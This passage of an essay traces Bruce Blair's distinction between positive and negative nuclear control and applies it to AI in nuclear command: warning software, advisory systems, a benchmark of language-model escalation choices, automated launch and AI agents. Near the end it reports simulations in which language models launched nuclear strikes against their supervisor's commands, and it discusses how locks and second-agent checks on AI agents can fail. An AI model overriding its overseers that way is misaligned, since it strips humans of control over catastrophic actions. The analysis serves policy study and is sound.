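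Another objection is that the ability to launch promptly helps deter an attack. Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the Soviets would see less point in attacking the Minuteman fields if the missiles might already have been launched. Under a Reagan directive quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. In its 2018 posture review, the Trump administration likewise kept part of the force on daily alert, partly to deter a surprise first strike.

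This argument requires only that an enemy think a president might launch on warning, even if no president ever would. Blair answered that deterrence comes from weapons that can survive an attack, whatever their alert level, and that keeping an enemy uncertain increases the risk that it will misjudge. McDonnell thought a surprise attack unlikely because the submarines could devastate any attacker. He also objected that the official review never compared the risk of such an attack with the risk of a mistaken launch.

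Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, gave some support to Blair's remedy without sharing his diagnosis. Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s found that the command system would assure massive retaliation after a Soviet first strike, which counts against Blair's 1985 book. He also opposed further cuts to strategic weapons. Yet he argued that a response to a surprise attack could reasonably wait many hours, and that launch under attack should be an option only at extreme levels of alert, and never the default. The case for waiting is even stronger if the command system was more robust than Blair believed.

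Defenders of current practice also dislike the phrase "hair trigger", which suggests a gun that goes off at a touch. A Minuteman launch needs a coded order and more than one officer, so the phrase is misleading as a description of the locks. Blair mostly used it to describe how quickly the missiles can be launched. They fire as soon as they receive a short stream of computer code, and they have no way to check whether it came from an authorized source.

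In the 1990s, a classified Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have taken over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force did not make the same change for its missile crews, because a surprise attack might have destroyed their missiles during the delay. None of these safeguards would stop a launch that the president had ordered because of a false alarm.

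The plan's reliance on submarines is a more serious problem. Blair and colleagues counted 445 targets and assumed that conventional and cyber weapons could cover 30 percent of them, which leaves about 310 for nuclear weapons. If an enemy sank one of the three submarines at sea, the other two would carry only 256 warheads. Blair would have said that far fewer could deter an attack, but by its own count the plan leaves little room for losses. As insurance, bombers would go on alert if submarines became easier to find, and some might do so in peacetime if the United States feared it would not notice an enemy breakthrough in finding them. Loading bombers takes 12 to 24 hours even with weapons stored at their bases, so they would be little help without advance notice.

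Communications are the hardest part. Blair and colleagues listed threats from anti-satellite weapons, malicious code hidden in commercial parts, and Russian submarines off the East Coast that could fire cruise missiles at Washington. They called the repairs an "immense but surmountable challenge". But they wanted de-alerting to begin soon, and said the United States could take its whole force off alert without waiting for Russia. A de-alerted force needs a command system that works for days after an attack, so de-alerting before the repairs were finished would weaken positive control. A cautious government would probably strengthen the command system first, or at least take only part of the force off alert until it had.

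Neither country had adopted the plan when Blair died. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama both questioned the alert posture, but neither changed it as president. In 2018 about 95 percent of the 400 deployed Minuteman missiles were ready to launch, and remarks by Vladimir Putin that October strongly suggested that Russia also planned to launch on warning. Neither government has since announced de-alerting on a scale close to what Blair proposed. As of 2026 both appear to have kept the option of launching within minutes, but how readily either would use it is secret.

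## 2018 to 2026: the distinction applied to artificial intelligence and automated command

While Blair was arguing for a slower launch process, other analysts were asking what would happen if computers took over more of it. Few of them used the terms "positive control" and "negative control." The clearest use of both is in Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of AI in American nuclear command. Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, defines the terms much as Blair did, but he treats the pair as another name for the "always/never rule" and cites Pentagon documents for it rather than Blair.

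Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, took the always/never dilemma from Scott Sagan and cited Blair only for facts, such as Moscow's automated network for broadcasting battle orders. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) cited Blair's 1985 book on the vulnerability of warning systems and command procedures. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, used a different framework, from the political scientist Barry Posen. The distinction between positive and negative control seems to have reached the debate about AI mostly through Pentagon manuals and Sagan's work, so many people who use it may not connect it with Blair.

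### Who has most reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues argued that the governments least sure of their ability to retaliate have the most reason to automate. By automation they mainly meant older software that follows rules written by people. They thought machine learning, which picks up patterns from data, was still too unreliable for nuclear operations. Even rule-based software tends to work well in the conditions its designers expected and badly in others. A government confident it could retaliate has little reason to accept that risk, but one that fears a disarming attack may accept it to make its response faster or more certain.

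Such a government might also put its forces on higher alert, give field commanders launch authority in advance, or adopt a doctrine of striking first. Together with automated launch, these are nearly the same four responses Blair described in the Cold War, for nearly the same reasons. Blair, however, found the weakness mainly in the command system, while Horowitz and colleagues counted anything that might prevent retaliation, including vulnerable missiles and submarines. They also expected the United States to be among the cautious countries because its forces were secure, whereas Blair thought American planners had been insecure enough to make launch on warning nearly compulsory.

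The Cold War supports a weaker version of the argument. Both superpowers worried about decapitation, but the Soviets built Perimeter while American presidents predelegated authority. Insecurity may therefore explain why a government gives up some negative control, but not which safeguard it gives up. The 2019 paper also gives a motive for automating that is missing from Blair's account. A regime that fears a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people can control them, which would strengthen negative control against its own officers.

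China was the best contemporary evidence for the argument. Horowitz and colleagues, citing research by Lora Saalman, reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about believing a false alarm, and that they were investing in AI partly for this reason. American generals, by contrast, disliked even the idea of a nuclear bomber without a crew. Both countries behaved as the argument would predict, although two cases are too few to test it.

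### Warning

Computers have interpreted warning data for decades. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles with the highest level of confidence, and its screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the satellites had detected only a flash. If the screen had displayed "flash", operators would have had to take an extra step to interpret it, but they would have been less likely to accept the computer's conclusion without question.

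Faster warning strengthens positive control because it leaves more time to send an order before the warheads land. Its effect on negative control depends on the mistakes the software makes. A good program might dismiss a false alarm that a tired operator would believe. But Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a case where a program would probably have done worse. The exercise tape that caused an American false alarm, which he dates to November 1979, contained the sensor data that a real attack would have produced. An AI system that judged only by those data would almost certainly have reported an attack, because recognizing the alarm as false required information from outside the data.

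### Advice to leaders

Other programs combine evidence and suggest what to do. They could help positive control by showing which forces and options are still available to a president who has six minutes to decide. But a leader might also order a launch because of bad advice from such a program, which would be a failure of negative control. The order would be authentic, so coded locks would not stop it.

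The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built an early system of this kind called VRYAN. It compared American and Soviet strength and was meant to show when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted the leadership's belief that the United States wanted the ability to win with a first strike. The program's results then reinforced that belief and added to Soviet fears during a NATO exercise in 1983.

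Keeping a person in charge doesn't solve this problem if the person defers to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defense missiles in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final decision on whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found that this trust was common throughout the Patriot force.

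Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, worries in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know that AI has influenced the advice they receive. He gives the example of an analyst who might use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for a routine assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning. He wants officials to disclose any such use in work that supports nuclear options. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, similarly object to rules based on whether there is a "human in the loop", because a program that only gives advice can still shape a decision to kill.

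Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested what language models would recommend. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war, and varied which country was deciding and how the situation was described. They ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times on each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models.

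In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. The scenarios have no correct answers, and a threat might sometimes be sensible, so these rates don't show that the models were wrong.

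The inconsistency is more worrying. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary at random, so some disagreement was expected. But an adviser who asks a model once would see one confident answer and no sign that the next might differ. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike also made three of the models choose nuclear options more often.

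### Launch

Automatic launch strengthens positive control the most if the term means only ensuring that retaliation happens. It strengthens positive control less under Blair's definition, because the president no longer gives the order. It also removes the person who might refuse to act on a false alarm. Even Perimeter may have kept such a person. Horowitz and colleagues describe officers in a bunker making the final decision, whereas Blair described missiles launching without their crews.

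Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. But Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because new weapons were leaving too little time to react. Blair saw the same problem but wanted the opposite remedy, forces and leaders that could survive long enough that they would not need to respond quickly.

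Crewless bombers and torpedoes are a less extreme form of automation. A drone could stay in the air much longer than a crewed bomber, which would make it harder to destroy on the ground, but it would have no crew to stop it if an enemy took over its controls. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that it could fly home if it lost contact, much as the Air Force's bombers of 1958 would have done. They doubt this would always work, noting that an American stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011.

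A government might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable. An enemy may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, but fear of the consequences would not stop a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In some versions Putin kept the decision to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Each participant in the first two experiments saw one of these threats, while the members of Parliament in the third saw both, in random order.

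| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the threat | Support for defying the threat | Belief that Russia would launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
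| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (0.56 points) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

The second experiment omitted a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on willingness to defy Russia was then too small to distinguish from chance, so the first result may have depended partly on strong wording. The results from Parliament are harder to interpret because automation made members less willing to defy the threat but hardly changed their estimate of how likely Russia was to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

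The experiments are modest evidence that automation could help a government frighten its opponents. They tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, so they provide little evidence about retaliation after decapitation. Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to prove, as Horowitz and colleagues had noted in 2019, because the commitment would be hidden in software. Still, the result adds a motive missing from Blair's account. The governments he described accepted weaker negative control in order to survive an attack, whereas here a government would weaken it on purpose because the loss of control makes the threat work.

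### The trap in "positive human control"

Writers on AI and nuclear weapons often call for "positive human control", which usually means that a person must take a deliberate action before a weapon can be used. Horowitz and colleagues use the phrase to explain nuclear surety, the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. "Positive" has the same sense here as it had for the Air Force in 1958, so the phrase mainly describes what Blair called negative control.

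If a decapitation strike leaves nobody to send the codes, positive human control is intact because no weapon can fire without a person, but positive control in Blair's sense has failed.

Both meanings appear in the opening pages of Hays's study. He defines positive control in Blair's sense, then quotes Section 1638 of the American defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The section states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also mentions as safeguards the working of the weapons and the checking of messages from command authorities. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* summarizes the section as calling for a human in the loop. That summary is fair for carrying out an order, but the passage Hays quotes does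 not mention warning or advice.

Strategic Command's wording is broader. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that the United States would keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" ought to include warning and advice. But Lin objects that a fully automated chain could run from the sensors to a confident recommendation, leaving the president as the only human in the loop, with no other information to judge it by. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command.

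In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a Chinese account that Lin quotes. The nonbinding statement covers only the decision itself, not warning or advice. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had made some commitment to human control.

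Other governments could not easily check whether a state was keeping such a commitment. Lin argues that inspectors would have to see the code actually running on a computer to know what it was doing.

### Could AI ease the tension?

AI could probably do the most good in communications. Horowitz and colleagues suggest drones that relay messages if satellites fail, and networks that repair themselves after an attack. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, also identifies reliable communications and early warning as uses of AI in nuclear command. A network that survives makes retaliation more certain without making a mistaken launch easier, so it could support Blair's plan for a force that can wait.

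Better sensors might also help. Lowering the threshold for launch catches more real attacks but causes more mistakes, while a better sensor could in principle catch more attacks without causing more mistakes. The difficulty is that one program may interpret all the sensors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 100, independently of each other. Both will do so on the same day only once in 10,000 days. If a shared program interprets both, and on one day in 1,000 makes an error that causes them to appear to agree, false agreement becomes about eleven times as common. Military staff might also trust the result more, because it would look like confirmation from two sources.

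It would also be hard to prove that the program was reliable. Horowitz and colleagues note that there are no data on what reliably indicates that a nuclear attack is coming. False alarms are more common, but there are perhaps too few to test the program. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misjudges fewer than one false alarm in 10,000, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 of them without a mistake. Barrett and colleagues used American figures for 1977 to 1983, in which the busiest year had 255 alarms serious enough for a first-level conference. At that rate, the test would take more than a century. Simulated alarms would be faster, but they would include only the problems that their designers had thought of.

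Time saved by AI might not give the president longer to decide. Horowitz and colleagues warn that faster reactions could help one country but leave both worse off if its rival speeds up too. Johnson expects pressure to decide quickly in a conventional war to leave less time and fewer options for de-escalation. An automated warning system therefore gives a president more time only if the government decides in advance not to use the time saved to launch faster.

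AI might undermine Blair's remedy by helping an enemy find the submarines it depended on. Shanahan considered this one of the most destabilizing possibilities. Horowitz and colleagues were skeptical because an attacker would have to find and follow every submarine, pass information between sensors through water that carries signals poorly, and bring weapons within range of the whole fleet at almost the same time. Small underwater drones have limited range and endurance, and submarines could destroy them or use decoys. But they added that a government might raise its alert level or predelegate authority merely because it believed its forces had become easier to find.

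The value of AI in warning therefore depends on which nuclear forces a country has. Lin observes that a country without silo missiles would have less to fear from a false warning, because it would have no missiles that it needed to launch before an attack destroyed them. He takes no position on whether the United States should retire its silo missiles. Blair wanted to retire them for reasons unrelated to AI, but doing so would also make AI errors less dangerous.

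### From missiles to AI agents

Few analysts seem to have extended Blair's distinction to AI systems in general. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, borrow from nuclear policy, but they draw on arms control between states rather than command within a state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that governments could bring AI into humanity's "control loop" in war because of threats that may be exaggerated. This warning resembles Blair's argument about fear and safeguards but does not use his terms.

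Shanahan comes closest to applying Blair's distinction to AI. He discusses AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little or no human direction. He expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them toward particular tasks. In Blair's terms, negative control would be harder than positive control.

Unlike a missile, such an agent can act without an order if it has access to a computer network. A missile stays in its silo until someone launches it, so withholding the code is usually enough to prevent its use. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Although no real weapons were involved, the result shows that an order not to act is a much weaker safeguard than a lock.

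A launch crew is a better comparison for an AI agent, since both can act without orders. The Air Force limited that risk by requiring two officers for a launch, letting other crews block it, and eventually keeping the code elsewhere. Withholding the code is the easiest of these safeguards to copy. An agent without the password for a weapon or a bank account can't use it unless the agent finds another way in. A second agent is a less reliable check than a second officer if both agents run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake. Locks also protect only against actions that someone has thought to lock, and an agent could do harm through a series of ordinary steps that each looked permissible.

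Another safeguard would follow the example of the bombers of 1958, which needed an order to continue. An AI agent may keep working until someone tells it to stop, but its designers could make it halt unless a person regularly renewed its permission. A broken connection would then stop useful work as well as harmful work.
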